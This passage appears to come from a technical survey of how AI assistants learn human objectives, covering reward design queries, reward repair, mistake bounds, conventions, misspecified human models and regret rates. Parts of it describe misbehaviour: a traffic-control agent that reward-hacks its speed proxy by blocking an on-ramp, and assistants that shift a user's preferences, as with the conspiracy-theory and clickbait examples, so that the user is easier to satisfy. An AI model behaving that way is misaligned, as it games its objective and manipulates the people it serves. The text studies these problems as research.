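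where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the assistant's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain on average if it knew θ. If two proxies lead to equally good behaviour whatever the objective is, the designer tosses a coin. Both terms are then one bit, and the query is worth nothing. Checking every possible list takes too long, since 100 proxies make about 75 million lists of five. Mindermann and colleagues add one proxy at a time, which takes about 500 evaluations, and found that this worked as well as searching 10,000 random lists.

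They tested the method on flight shopping and on a grid where the robot had to learn which of 20 objects to approach. Most experiments used a million candidate rewards, and each run had 20 queries. After each query, they measured regret in 100 new environments. Lists of five proxies chosen for information gain did much better than random lists of five and than repeatedly asking for the best proxy overall. Longer lists gave better results on the first query, but short ones overtook the full set of proxies after as few as five queries. Someone who chooses from the full set gives much the same answer every time, while a short list makes them compare options they would otherwise never consider.

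The limit of log₂ *k* bits for a choice among *k* actions applies to these queries too, so a pick from a list of five conveys at most 2.32 bits. Singling out one of a million equally likely rewards takes 19.9 bits, so the assistant needs at least nine answers, even if the designer never errs. Mindermann and colleagues also tried queries in which the designer sets one weight while the others stay fixed. With nine possible settings, the minimum falls to seven answers. No method can need fewer answers than these minimums, but active inverse reward design may need many more, and Mindermann and colleagues do not prove how quickly it learns. Their designer was a program that chose according to the same likelihood, with the same β, that the assistant used to interpret its choices.

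Queries in a single environment still cannot reveal the weight of a feature that the environment lacks. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the robot collects environments as it meets them and asks the same query in each one, planning cautiously in the meantime. In grid simulations, active inverse reward design came close to the best performance after about 50 queries but never found the true reward exactly. The batch version found it after 30 answers with one set of batch sizes, and after only 10 when it asked one five-way query in each of ten environments, which suggests that a new environment teaches the robot more than a new query in an old one. When each batch introduced features that earlier ones lacked, the batch version needed about 40 answers.

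The number of queries understates the person's work, because the person answers separately in every environment. When Liampas asked for only one answer per batch, the posterior did not converge on any reward. Ten answers can also be enough only if the list of candidate rewards is finite, since ten five-way choices can distinguish at most 9.8 million candidates. While still uncertain about the reward, the cautious robot often stayed close to its starting point and missed rewards it could have collected safely.

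### Repairing the proxy

Both kinds of query start from a list of possible rewards. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) instead keep the designer's proxy reward and learn a correction to add to it. In each round, the agent trains on the current reward, and the person compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which might be an older controller or one trained to imitate a few human examples. The agent then fits the correction to all the comparisons so far.

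Many corrections would fit the same comparisons, so the method penalizes two kinds of change. The first is changing the reward where the proxy already ranked a pair correctly. The second is raising the reward of the better behaviour, rather than lowering that of the worse one, where the proxy ranked a pair wrongly. The reasoning is that most bad proxies overvalue a few actions. For example, a traffic controller in one test case earns reward for average speed and learns to block a motorway on-ramp so that no slow cars can join. The penalties fade over the rounds, in case the proxy is wrong in some other way.

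Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the regret of one variant grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the true value of a path is linear in known features, that both features and weights are bounded, and that the person's probability of preferring the better path rises with its advantage along a logistic curve. It also requires the agent to switch to comparing the two policies it is most uncertain about whenever its usual pair is much less informative. The constant in the bound can be very large because it includes a factor κ that grows exponentially with the largest possible difference in value. If that difference is 10, κ is about 22,000.

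The rate is the same, up to constants, as for an earlier method that learns the entire reward from comparisons, so the theorem does not show that starting with a proxy speeds up learning. The evidence that it does comes from experiments on four tasks: pandemic rules, insulin dosing, traffic and a small gardening grid. After two updates, reward repair performed much better than every alternative in three tasks and as well as the best one in traffic. By the end, it matched or beat all of them in every task.

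Those experiments left out the switch to the most uncertain pair because finding that pair is intractable in large problems. The √T bound therefore does not cover them. For this simpler version, a separate theorem shows that once the agent's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, provided the person's comparisons are free of error and cover every pair of paths. The theorem does not bound how long the policy takes to stop changing. The experiments' comparisons were of whole paths and came from the true reward function plus noise. In the insulin task, a human would have had to compare two records of 5,760 steps each.

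Of the work on rewards described so far, only reward repair has a proven rate, and the proof does not cover the version that did well in those four tasks. The query counts for the two active methods were measured on programs that behave as the assistant expects.

### Correcting only what surprises

Amin and colleagues ask less of the person, who shows the best policy only when the assistant's policy is worse by more than ε. Each task has its own known reward, such as points for parking, and the person's hidden objective adds concerns that stay the same across tasks.

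The assistant keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in *d* dimensions, that contains every objective still possible. It acts as if the objective were the point at the centre, *c*. When the person corrects it, the policy they show is better than the assistant's under the true objective θ, but no better under *c*. The features of the two policies therefore define a flat cut through the centre, with θ on a known side. The assistant discards the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left.

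Each cut reduces the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))), which is about 4.4 percent when *d* is 10. The volume cannot shrink forever, because no cut ever removes an objective within ε/2 of the true one. Comparing the first volume with the smallest possible one gives

mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε).

With 10 parameters and ε = 0.01, this comes to 1,571.

Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm makes at least a constant times d log(1/ε) mistakes. Their proof uses tasks that each depend on a single weight, with the known reward chosen so that the assistant has even odds of being right. The assistant errs on half of the *d* weights in each pass, and each pass halves the range in which every weight can lie. This gives about 33 mistakes in the same example, so the worst case there is between 33 and 1,571. The ratio between the two formulas grows roughly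 in proportion to *d*.

If the assistant chooses the tasks, the number of parameters doesn't affect how many demonstrations it needs, because the binary search described earlier works on every weight at once and still needs only about seven. In an intermediate case, the assistant sets the task's reward but cannot change the environment, and some weights may be impossible to learn. If every available policy visits the same states equally often, all of them are optimal and a demonstration reveals nothing about the weights.

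These bounds assume that the person shows how often their policy visits each state, which nobody can do directly. Amin and colleagues extend the method to a person who shows a single path, starting from the state where the assistant went wrong because a path from the beginning might never reach that state. Single paths are noisy, so the assistant collects a batch of them before it makes a cut. This multiplies the bound by roughly 1/ε², or 10,000 when ε is 0.01.

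### A limit from counting candidates

When the possible objectives form a finite list, a much smaller bound holds. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, consider an assistant that answers a series of questions, each of which can have many right answers. After each attempt, the person shows one right answer. It may differ from the assistant's answer even when that was right too, and nobody tells the assistant whether it made a mistake. The assistant proceeds as follows:

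1. Give every candidate objective a weight of 1.
2. Choose the answer that is right under the candidates with the largest total weight.
3. After seeing the person's answer, set the weight of every candidate under which it is wrong to zero.
4. Among the rest, double the weight of every candidate under which the assistant's own answer was wrong.

The assistant picks the answer with the most weight behind it, so the candidates removed in step 3 weigh at least as much as the doubling in step 4 adds. The total weight therefore never rises. The true objective is never removed, and its weight doubles with every mistake, reaching 2ᴹ after M mistakes. This cannot exceed the starting total N, the number of candidates, so M is at most log₂ N. With a million candidates, the assistant makes at most 19 mistakes, however long it works.

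Step 4 is essential because an assistant that only removes candidates and goes with the majority can make 499,999 mistakes on some lists of a million. Offering several drafts reduces mistakes further. If the assistant offers four and fails only when all of them are wrong, the logarithm changes to base 5 and the limit falls to eight mistakes.

The bound is the same whichever right answer the person shows, whether they choose it to teach, pick it out of habit or change their choice in response to the assistant's last attempt. For the same reason, it is no tighter when the person teaches well. Inverse reward design lacks this protection because its inferences depend on how probable the person's choice was.

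Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, show that the bound of log₂ N mistakes cannot be improved in general. They study a program that must produce new members of an unknown set after seeing examples, and for every N they construct a list of N sets on which an adversary can force ⌊log₂ N⌋ mistakes. Any algorithm for the question-answering problem also solves theirs, so the limit applies to both. They also extend the upper bound to infinite lists, where the number of mistakes grows with the logarithm of the true set's position. In their setting, the program makes at most 60 mistakes when the true set is in the millionth place.

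As with the ellipsoid, the mistakes can come late. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of two sets with *n* members in common. The program can be right *n* times while the examples come from the overlap, then make its only mistake on the next attempt.

Related work measures regret when the person acts in each of *T* rounds and the assistant sees each choice. If the person always takes the best action and value is linear in *n* unknown weights, *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) proves that regret is at most of order *n* ln *T*. A learner that sees noisy rewards instead of the person's choices cannot do better than order *n*√*T*. For some families of discrete options, *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) gives bounds that stop growing with *T*. Regret of order *n* is unavoidable because there are *n* weights to learn.

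### A person who misses some errors

People overlook mistakes, or notice them and don't bother to respond. Amin and colleagues suggest that a flaw the person doesn't notice should not count as a mistake. This is reasonable for matters of taste, but much less so for a harm that shows up later, such as a subscription that renews at a higher price.

Suppose instead that errors the person misses also count, and that the person corrects each error with probability at least *p*, whatever has happened before. Every correction is still right, so it still cuts the ellipsoid or doubles the weight of the true objective. The old bound now limits the number of corrections. Since the person corrects at least a share *p* of the errors on average, the expected number of errors is at most the old bound divided by *p*.

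| Share of errors corrected | Expected errors at most: ellipsoid, 10 parameters, ε = 0.01 | Expected errors at most: weights, a million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,571 | 19 |
| Half | 3,142 | 38 |
| One in ten | 15,710 | 190 |

Both guarantees still hold under this kind of inattention, but they weaken by an amount that is easy to calculate. They fail if the person never corrects one type of error, because *p* is then zero for that type and the assistant can repeat that error in every task without exceeding the limit on corrections.

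Guarantees about how quickly the assistant learns also weaken if the person corrects errors less and less often. Suppose the chance of a correction is 1/n for the *n*th error. The expected number of corrections then reaches 19 only after about 100 million errors. If the chance falls as 1/n², the expected total never exceeds 1.65, and the assistant may go on making mistakes indefinitely. A person who trusts the assistant more as it improves, and therefore checks it less, could produce either pattern.

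A single wrong correction can cut the true objective out of the ellipsoid, or set its weight to zero, and neither method can bring it back. Joshi and colleagues also give a version that reduces weights by a fraction instead of removing candidates. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, with one setting of that fraction, M wrong examples raise the limit to 2(M + log₂ N), so ten of them raise it from 19 to 59 for a list of a million candidates.

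Learning also depends heavily on how the assistant interprets silence. The calculations for the table assume that the assistant does not update its weights when the person does not respond. Many products instead record an uncorrected output as accepted. Under the strict rule, the first missed error would then eliminate the true objective. Under the softer rule with the same setting, a corrected error multiplies the true objective's weight by 1.5, and a missed one multiplies it by 0.75. On average, the weight grows only if the person corrects more than about 42 percent of errors. Below that share, the guarantee fails, although the assistant would still have learned from the same person, more slowly, if it had ignored their silence.

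## When learning converges, and to what

The mistake bounds hold because a correction always means that the answer the person shows is right. Most other actions can change meaning as the two players adapt to each other. Three things may settle as they adapt: the assistant's belief about the objective, the pair's behaviour, and the convention that links the person's actions to what they want. Any of these can settle without the others, and none has to settle on the best outcome.

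### Belief, behaviour and convention

Suppose an email user and their email client need a way to mark urgent messages. The user can star them or leave them unread, and the client can look for stars or for unread messages. The table gives invented scores for how well the pair does in a day. Leaving urgent messages unread works less well than starring them because unimportant messages stay unread too.

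| | Client looks for stars | Client looks for unread messages |
|---|---|---|
| User stars urgent messages | 10 | 0 |
| User leaves them unread | 0 | 6 |

If the pair has settled on unread messages, either player would lose all 6 points by switching alone. Each policy is a best response to the other, so the pair is in a Nash equilibrium, but they could earn 10 points by both switching to stars. The user gains by switching only if the client is more than 37.5 percent likely to be looking for stars. Neither player has any external regret, because neither could have earned more by changing policy alone, but their assistance regret grows by 4 points a day. Both may know every number in the table, so the assistant can understand the objective perfectly and still miss the best outcome.

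Behaviour can also settle while the robot's belief stays where it started. In the block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, each correctly placed block earns a point and each misplaced one loses a point. Suppose the robot starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the person wants the first shape. If the person puts their block at the side whichever shape they want, the robot learns nothing. Like the literal robot with a low prior for the first shape, it completes the second shape wherever the person puts their block. The pair therefore earns 0 points when the person wants the first shape and 2 when they want the second, an average of 1.4. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, although a clear code would earn 2 points every time.

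As with the red and blue buttons, several codes may work equally well. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' model, the person's policy assigns an action to every preference they might have, and the assistant's policy assigns a response to every action. With five preferences that each need a different response, and five actions to signal them, 120 codes work perfectly. Two players who each picked one at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of agreeing. If both players start from literal behaviour, they reach the same code, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe as a Schelling focal point, a choice that people make independently because it stands out, such as noon for a meeting when nobody has set a time. Without such a starting point, the pair has to find a code through repeated play, and may end up with one like the email user's unread messages.

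### A convergence proof with no rate

A 2016 workshop on preference specification produced a convergence proof for a very general assistance game. In this game, neither player sees the other's actions directly. Only the person sees the rewards, but the assistant could calculate them from its observations if it knew the reward function. The assistant starts with a prior that includes the true function, and maximises the reward it expects given its current belief.

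The proof requires an assistant that is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the average gap between its results and the best possible ones shrinks to zero. An assistant that uses Thompson sampling has this property. It draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again.

An assistant can learn how a person behaves only if its prior gave that behaviour some probability. This condition, known as a grain of truth, is hard to meet when both players are learning. Each player's policy depends on predictions about the other, so a prior that covers only simple policies will usually leave out the ones these players adopt. MIRI (2016) reports that Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found a class of policies that avoids this problem. These policies can consult a reflective oracle, which no real computer has. It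 is an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the oracle.

The person's policy must belong to the same class and be asymptotically optimal too. Under these assumptions, each player ends up close to what they judge to be a best response. But the assistant judges this by the reward it believes in, which may be wrong.

The last premise, teachability, closes this gap. It assumes that if the assistant keeps misjudging the value of some policy by more than ε, the person also keeps losing more than ε compared with the best they could do. The person therefore always has a way to correct the assistant, and loses value by not using it. Once the person stops losing more than ε, the assistant must have learned the value of every policy to within ε, and the two are at an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain more than ε by changing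 policy alone.

The stated premises don't quite support this step. A person's average loss can shrink to zero even if they keep making serious errors, as long as those errors become increasingly rare. For instance, someone who errs in round *t* with probability 1/*t*, independently of earlier rounds, will keep making errors forever. Teachability only requires the person's errors to keep recurring, so in this case it doesn't limit how wrong the assistant stays. The argument does work if the person's per-round loss, and not just the average, shrinks to zero.

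The proof's author also doubts the teachability assumption, conceding that it is something of a cheat because it combines several steps. The person has to convey the information, the assistant has to change its behaviour, and both have to move to better policies, all soon enough for the person to benefit. The assumption has to hold even for policies that the assistant never uses. The author is also uncomfortable requiring the person to become optimal, since the assistant is meant to help people who are less capable than it is. A possible defence is that a person might approach optimal behaviour by using a very capable assistant.

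None of the premises limits how long learning can take. Asymptotic optimality allows the gap to close at any speed, and teachability allows any delay before a lesson takes effect. Even for Thompson sampling alone, guaranteeing sublinear regret also requires assuming recoverability, according to a summary from the Future of Humanity Institute, where Leike was a research fellow. Maximising the believed reward also gives the assistant no extra reason to seek information about the true reward. The proof guarantees only an equilibrium, and the email pair's 6 points would satisfy that guarantee.

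### What varying the assistant's policy reveals

An assistant can learn more by changing the situation in which it watches the person. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) study an assistant that commits to a policy at the start of each episode. The person sees the policy and responds, and afterwards the assistant sees either the person's whole policy or just the path they took. In one test, the person steers a cart through a maze towards rewards whose locations only they know, and the assistant changes the maze by choosing which doors to unlock.

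Suppose the person can reach only one of two rooms, and that each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10 percent. If the rooms are equally far away and the person chooses room A, its reward must be at least as large as room B's. Repeating this maze reveals nothing more about someone who always responds optimally, but the assistant can learn more by lengthening the path to A. If the person still chooses A when it is three steps further away than B, but not when it is four, A's reward must be between 1.37 and 1.52 times as large as B's.

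The general rule extends a result by Ng and Russell. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities when the person follows their chosen policy, and P_b the matrix when they take action *b* instead, with the assistant's policy the same in both. A reward function *r* is consistent with the response if and only if

(P − P_b)(I − γP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action *b*.

The expression (I − γP)⁻¹ r gives the long-run value of each state, so the condition means that no single switch to *b* leads to better states on average. Each episode adds more of these inequalities, and the possible objectives are the reward functions that satisfy all of them.

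Some ambiguity about the reward function always remains, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to the reward in every state, never changes the person's best response. This is harmless because the assistant's best policy doesn't change either. A reward function with the same value in every state also fits any behaviour, so the algorithm discards it.

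Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that, for any objective, there is an ideal learning environment in which a single response reveals the objective up to this ambiguity. The result assumes that the person responds optimally and that the assistant can create any transition probabilities. The proof constructs two actions that are equally good under the true reward in every state but one. If the person then takes the same action everywhere, no different reward function fits, because each would make the other action better in at least one state.

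The assistant would have to know the reward to build this environment. It can still guess a reward, build the ideal environment for that guess, and check whether the person's response confirms it. However, this check can fail to confirm a correct guess if the person breaks ties between actions differently in different states. Few real assistants have enough control over a person's surroundings to do this.

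Their algorithm needs less control. In each episode it picks a reward function that fits all the responses so far and commits to the best policy for that function. The average regret goes to zero if the person responds optimally and breaks ties at random, and if every reward function that would lead the pair to a suboptimal policy conflicts with at least one of the person's optimal responses. The assistant may never identify the true reward function, because any function that leads to the same best policies works just as well.

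The proof divides the possible rewards into finitely many regions and shows that each high-regret episode has some chance of eliminating at least one. Counting regions gives no useful learning rate because there are so many possible policies. In the maze, which has 392 states and four actions, the person alone has about 10²³⁶ deterministic policies. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave open the question of regret bounds, which they expect to depend on how much the assistant can affect what happens.

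When people make errors, one unexpected move no longer rules out a reward function. Kleine Büning and colleagues then have the assistant estimate the reward together with β, the person's reliability. Planning also becomes harder, because standard methods rely on a single policy being best from every starting state, and there may be no such policy. The result on ideal environments and the proof about regret both assume an optimal person, so neither covers people who make errors.

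The experiments compared this approach, in which the assistant varies its policy, with watching the person respond to one randomly chosen policy. The maze was a 7-by-7 grid with rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the assistant could unlock two doors at a time. A second test used random environments with 200 states. When the person acted optimally and the assistant could see their whole policy, varying the assistant's policy led to much lower regret after only a few episodes. When the simulated person made errors (β = 10) and the assistant could see only their path, seeing more paths in the same environment helped, but seeing paths in new environments helped much more. The averages cover only 5 and 10 runs respectively, and the simulated person always responded to the current policy without trying to teach.

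### Converging on the wrong objective

All these methods interpret behaviour through a model of the human. If the model is wrong, more data can make the assistant more confident in a false conclusion. The email client in the first Bayes' rule example assumes that work-minded users open a work message first 80 percent of the time and sociable users 40 percent. Suppose a sociable user notices that the client buries unopened work messages and, to avoid missing any, starts opening one first 70 percent of the time. That is closer to the 80 percent assumed for work-minded users. After 100 typical clicks, the client gives odds of more than five million to one that the user cares more about work. In the long run, it would reach the same conclusion about any sociable user who opens work messages first more than about 61 percent of the time.

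The estimate generally moves towards whichever objective best predicts the person's behaviour under the assumed model. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examine how far this objective can be from the person's true one. They measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's actual behaviour, which is zero when the two match and grows as the model's predictions get worse.

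Hong and colleagues' first theorem is discouraging. For any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observed actions, they construct a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose objective the assistant infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. In their example, actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and a higher θ favours higher numbers. The person's θ is close to 0, but the person greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1, so an assistant that sees them choose 1 infers that θ is close to 1. Hong and colleagues think a bias is unlikely in practice to fall exactly where the assistant happened to observe the person.

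The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, the logarithm of that probability has a single peak as θ varies, and falls away from it at least as fast as a parabola. If *D* is the average divergence in the states the person visits, and *c* measures the curvature, then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D.

With unlimited data, the estimate predicts the person's behaviour at least as well as the true objective does, so moving from the estimate to the truth can worsen the fit by no more than *D*. Because of the curvature, a large move would worsen it by more than that, so the estimate must be close to the truth. If *c* is 1 and *D* is 0.02, the estimate is within about 0.2 of the truth. More observations do not tighten this bound, and halving it requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

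Hong and colleagues also bound *D* for particular biases. If the person discounts future rewards by γ* and the assistant assumes γ̃, then *D* is at most

2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. A similar bound covers people with false beliefs about what their actions will do. These formulas give little idea of the size of the error. With five actions, a top reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.9, the limit on *D* is 1,200.

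Log-concavity can fail in simple problems. Hong and colleagues describe a 3-by-3 grid in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing the person go up therefore supports two separate ranges of θ, and a small error in the model can shift the estimate from one range to the other.

Ordinary human biases can also cause serious mistakes. Evans (2017) gives the example of someone who smokes every week but wishes to quit. A method that treats their behaviour as optimal apart from random errors will conclude that they want to smoke. According to Evans, inferences from biased behaviour can be arbitrarily wrong even in simple problems of procrastination and temptation, but a method that models the bias can recover the true preferences. The model doesn't have to be exact. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming random errors when the person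 had a systematic bias greatly harmed inference, while assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength often worked much better.

Experiments by Hong and colleagues give similar results. They simulated people who were short-sighted, who overestimated their control, or who were still learning the task. In each case, a smaller error in the model of the person went with a smaller error in the inferred objective. They also recorded 10 people landing a simulated spacecraft. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The assistant's estimate of the landing site improved as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards a policy that imitated the players. The assistant had only one number to infer in all these tests, so they don't show how errors combine when an objective has many parts. The simulated and imitated policies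 also stayed fixed while the assistant learned, unlike those of a person who adapts.

### When the assistant changes the objective

So far the objective has been fixed, but people also change their minds, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the assistant. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) describes a robot that guides a pedestrian whose destination it doesn't know. The robot steers towards junctions where the pedestrian's choice will be informative, and if it concludes that they have switched destination, it updates its belief and adjusts its help. At every moment there is still a correct destination for the robot to infer, even though it can change.

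When the assistant itself changes the human's objective, it is no longer clear which objective it should learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual decision model so that the assistant's action can affect the next θ as well as the next state. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the assistant shows him some, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first showing is worth −100 by his original standards, and each later one is worth +100 by his new standards. No policy is best for both versions of Bob, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. Treating his preferences as part of the state doesn't remove the ambiguity, because someone still has to decide which version's preferences to use when evaluating the result.

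Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding. The table shows what five of them imply if Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories.

| Whose judgement counts | What the assistant does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Shows conspiracies if it plans at least three steps ahead | Rewards making him easier to satisfy |
| Bob at the end | Shows conspiracies, even when planning one step ahead | Ignores his earlier objections |
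| Bob at the start | Does nothing | Would keep him a believer if he had started as one |
| Bob now, with no thought for later steps | Does nothing | Allows harm that comes with an immediate reward, such as clickbait |
| Every possible Bob must find the result at least as good as inaction | Does nothing | May forbid all useful help |

Relying on the person's initial wishes can even push them away from those wishes. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and then to stay one, although he is unhappy at every step. Measuring preferences again periodically doesn't solve the problem either, because once Bob becomes a believer, he will ask for more conspiracies.

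Changing how far ahead the assistant plans can help or hurt. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an assistant with a long enough horizon always benefits from influencing the person if the changed person yields a higher average reward than the unchanged one ever could. But a very short horizon favours clickbait, which earns reward immediately and loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason.

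These are small constructed examples, so they don't show how strongly real assistants change people, but they do undermine the usual measures of learning speed. If an assistant keeps Bob a believer, his preference stays stable, and the assistant's estimate of it can become very accurate because of that influence. Regret has the same problem, since the total depends on which version of Bob's preferences is used to calculate it.

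Carroll and colleagues separate learning from influence by comparing how the person's preferences develop when the assistant acts with how they would have developed if it had done nothing. An assistant that is always active never observes the second case. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues rule out influence by assuming that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, because regret can grow in proportion to *T* if later preferences may depend on earlier play.

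## Regret rates when both sides learn

The convergence proofs for two adapting players guarantee an outcome but set no limit on how long it takes to reach. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove limits on regret for a repeated assistance game, and give each player an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time. Their guarantee covers only about 63 percent of what the best pair of policies would earn, and it holds only if the person follows an algorithm as strictly as the assistant does.

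### A preference that changes every round

Each round has three steps:

1. The person sees their preference for this round and takes one of M_H possible actions.
2. The assistant sees the action, but not the preference, and takes one of M_A possible actions.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which depends on both actions and on the preference. The assistant sees the reward.

An invented example is a music player with two unlabelled buttons. Each day its owner wants music for working, exercising or relaxing. The owner presses a button, the player picks a playlist, and the reward is how well the playlist suits them.

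The assistant learns a convention, meaning which playlist to choose after each button. There is no single θ for it to find, because the owner's preference can change from round to round without any pattern. If the owner wanted the same thing every day, the assistant could ignore the buttons and find the right playlist by trial and error, because it sees the reward.

The assistant's algorithm relies on rewards, with no prior over objectives and no model of the human, so an assistant that saw only the button presses could not run it. The assistant sees only what its chosen playlist earned, while the person can work out what every combination of button and playlist would have earned that day.

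The formula for assistance regret has a factor α that can lower the benchmark:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward the players earned).

Setting α to 1 gives exact regret. The main theorems use α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. If the best pair would earn 0.9 per round, players who earn 0.57 have no regret on this measure. The email pair that settled on unread messages earned 6 of a possible 10 points a day, just short of the roughly 6.32 needed for no regret. A convention worth 6.4 points would meet that threshold, even if the pair never improved on it.

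### Finding a good convention

With ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first reduce the search to the assistant's 10¹⁰ policies. They can do this because, as in the method of Malik and colleagues, the person's best reply follows directly once the assistant's policy is fixed.

An assistant policy is a set of action pairs, one for each of the person's actions, such as {(button 1, piano), (button 2, dance)}. For a given preference θ, the value of a set S is the reward of the best pair in it:

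V_θ(S) = max r(a_H, a_A; θ), taken over the pairs (a_H, a_A) in S.

The table gives invented rewards for three playlists. In this example, pressing a button earns no reward, but in the general game the person's action can also earn one, as it does with the paperclips and staples.

| | Working | Exercising | Relaxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Electronic | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Dance | 0 | 1 | 0 |

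Suppose each preference comes up once in three days. If only one button works and it plays piano, the total is 1.7. If the first button already plays electronic music, for a total of 2.0, adding piano on the second button raises the total by just 0.6, to 2.6, because the owner would now choose piano only for relaxing.

A function with diminishing returns of this kind is submodular. Formally, if a set S contains a smaller set S′, then adding a new pair x gains no more with S than with S′:

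V(S ∪ {x}) − V(S) ≤ V(S′ ∪ {x}) − V(S′).

Every game of this type has the property because the person always uses the best available pair, so a new pair helps only for preferences where it beats the others.

Submodularity makes it easy to find a good set, though not always the best one. A greedy method that adds the most valuable playlist first would choose electronic and then piano, for a total of 2.6. The best choice is piano and dance, for a total of 2.7.

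Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a method from *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization* (2023), which works with fractions instead of definite choices, so a button might be half piano and half dance. The fractional problem is concave, so every local maximum is also a global maximum, and standard algorithms can improve the fractions a little after each round. A random draw then turns them into a definite policy.

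The factor of 63 percent comes from this draw. Suppose there are ten buttons and each is one tenth dance. The fractional problem counts these tenths as one whole dance button. But if the draw settles each button separately, the chance that at least one plays dance is 1 − (9/10)¹⁰, or 65 percent. With two buttons that are each half dance, the chance is 75 percent. As the number of buttons grows, the chance falls towards 1 − 1/e, which is 63.2 percent.

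### Why 63 percent is the limit

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, which most computer scientists believe is false. Their proof uses the maximum coverage problem, where the goal is to choose the *k* sets in a collection that together contain the most elements. For example, a health service that can afford *k* clinics might want to place them near as many villages as possible.

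This becomes an assistance game if each village is a preference and each possible clinic site is a response by the assistant. The person can send *k* different signals, which carry no reward themselves. The reward is 1 if the assistant picks a site near the person's village, and 0 otherwise. The assistant's policy assigns one site to each signal, so finding the best convention is the same as choosing the best *k* sites.

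Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is hard to distinguish collections in which some choice of *k* sets covers everything from those in which no such choice covers more than slightly over 63 percent. Suppose an efficient learning algorithm guaranteed 70 percent, with regret that grew more slowly than T. Someone could run it on villages drawn at random and check how many villages each of its policies covers. It would probably soon produce a policy covering close to 70 percent if the collection were of the first kind, but no such policy exists for the second. The algorithm would therefore solve a problem that is believed to be intractable.

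The 63 percent limit comes from computation, not from a lack of information, and it applies to the hardest large games. It doesn't affect the music player, which has only nine policies, because a computer can compare them all and find the best.

### A stable person and an adaptive assistant

The two players still have to arrive at the same convention, and nobody chooses both policies for them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues propose that the person plan as if they controlled both players. Before each round, the person's algorithm uses the list of past preferences to calculate a policy for each player, and the person follows their own policy. If the plan links button 2 to dance music, they press button 2 whenever they want to exercise, even while the assistant still responds with piano. The assistant tries different responses to each button until it finds the ones that earn the most.

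The person adapts only to their own past preferences. The algorithm never uses the assistant's moves, and the assistant has to do all the matching.

The regret of the actual pair splits into parts:

assistance regret ≤ central regret + tracking regret + δT.

Central regret is the gap between the benchmark and what the planned pair would earn. Tracking regret limits the further loss from the assistant not yet playing its half of the plan. Suppose the benchmark over 1,000 rounds is 600 points, the planned pair would have earned 570, and the actual pair earned 500. The plan accounts for 30 points of the regret and poor coordination for the other 70. The last term covers the small probability δ that the plan changes more often than expected. With δ = 1/T, it adds one point.

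Each time the human changes plan, some of what the assistant has learned becomes out of date. If the plan changes S times, tracking regret compares the assistant with a partner who also changes policy S times. External regret is not enough because it compares the assistant only with the best single policy. Suppose button 1 means piano for 500 rounds and dance for the next 500, and only the right playlist earns a point. An assistant that always plays piano earns 500 points, as many as any single response could, so its external regret is zero. Its tracking regret is 500, because a partner who switched to dance halfway through would earn 1,000.

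Ananthakrishnan and colleagues write in their abstract that the assistant can use any no-regret algorithm, but their theorem has the stronger requirement that the algorithm achieve the best possible rate of tracking regret.

The assistant's algorithm keeps a separate learner for each of the person's actions. Each learner uses Fixed-Share, which gives more weight to responses that have earned high rewards but always leaves some weight on the others. A response that was useless under the old plan can therefore regain weight quickly when it becomes the right one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the assistant's tracking regret is at most of order M_H √(M_A T S).

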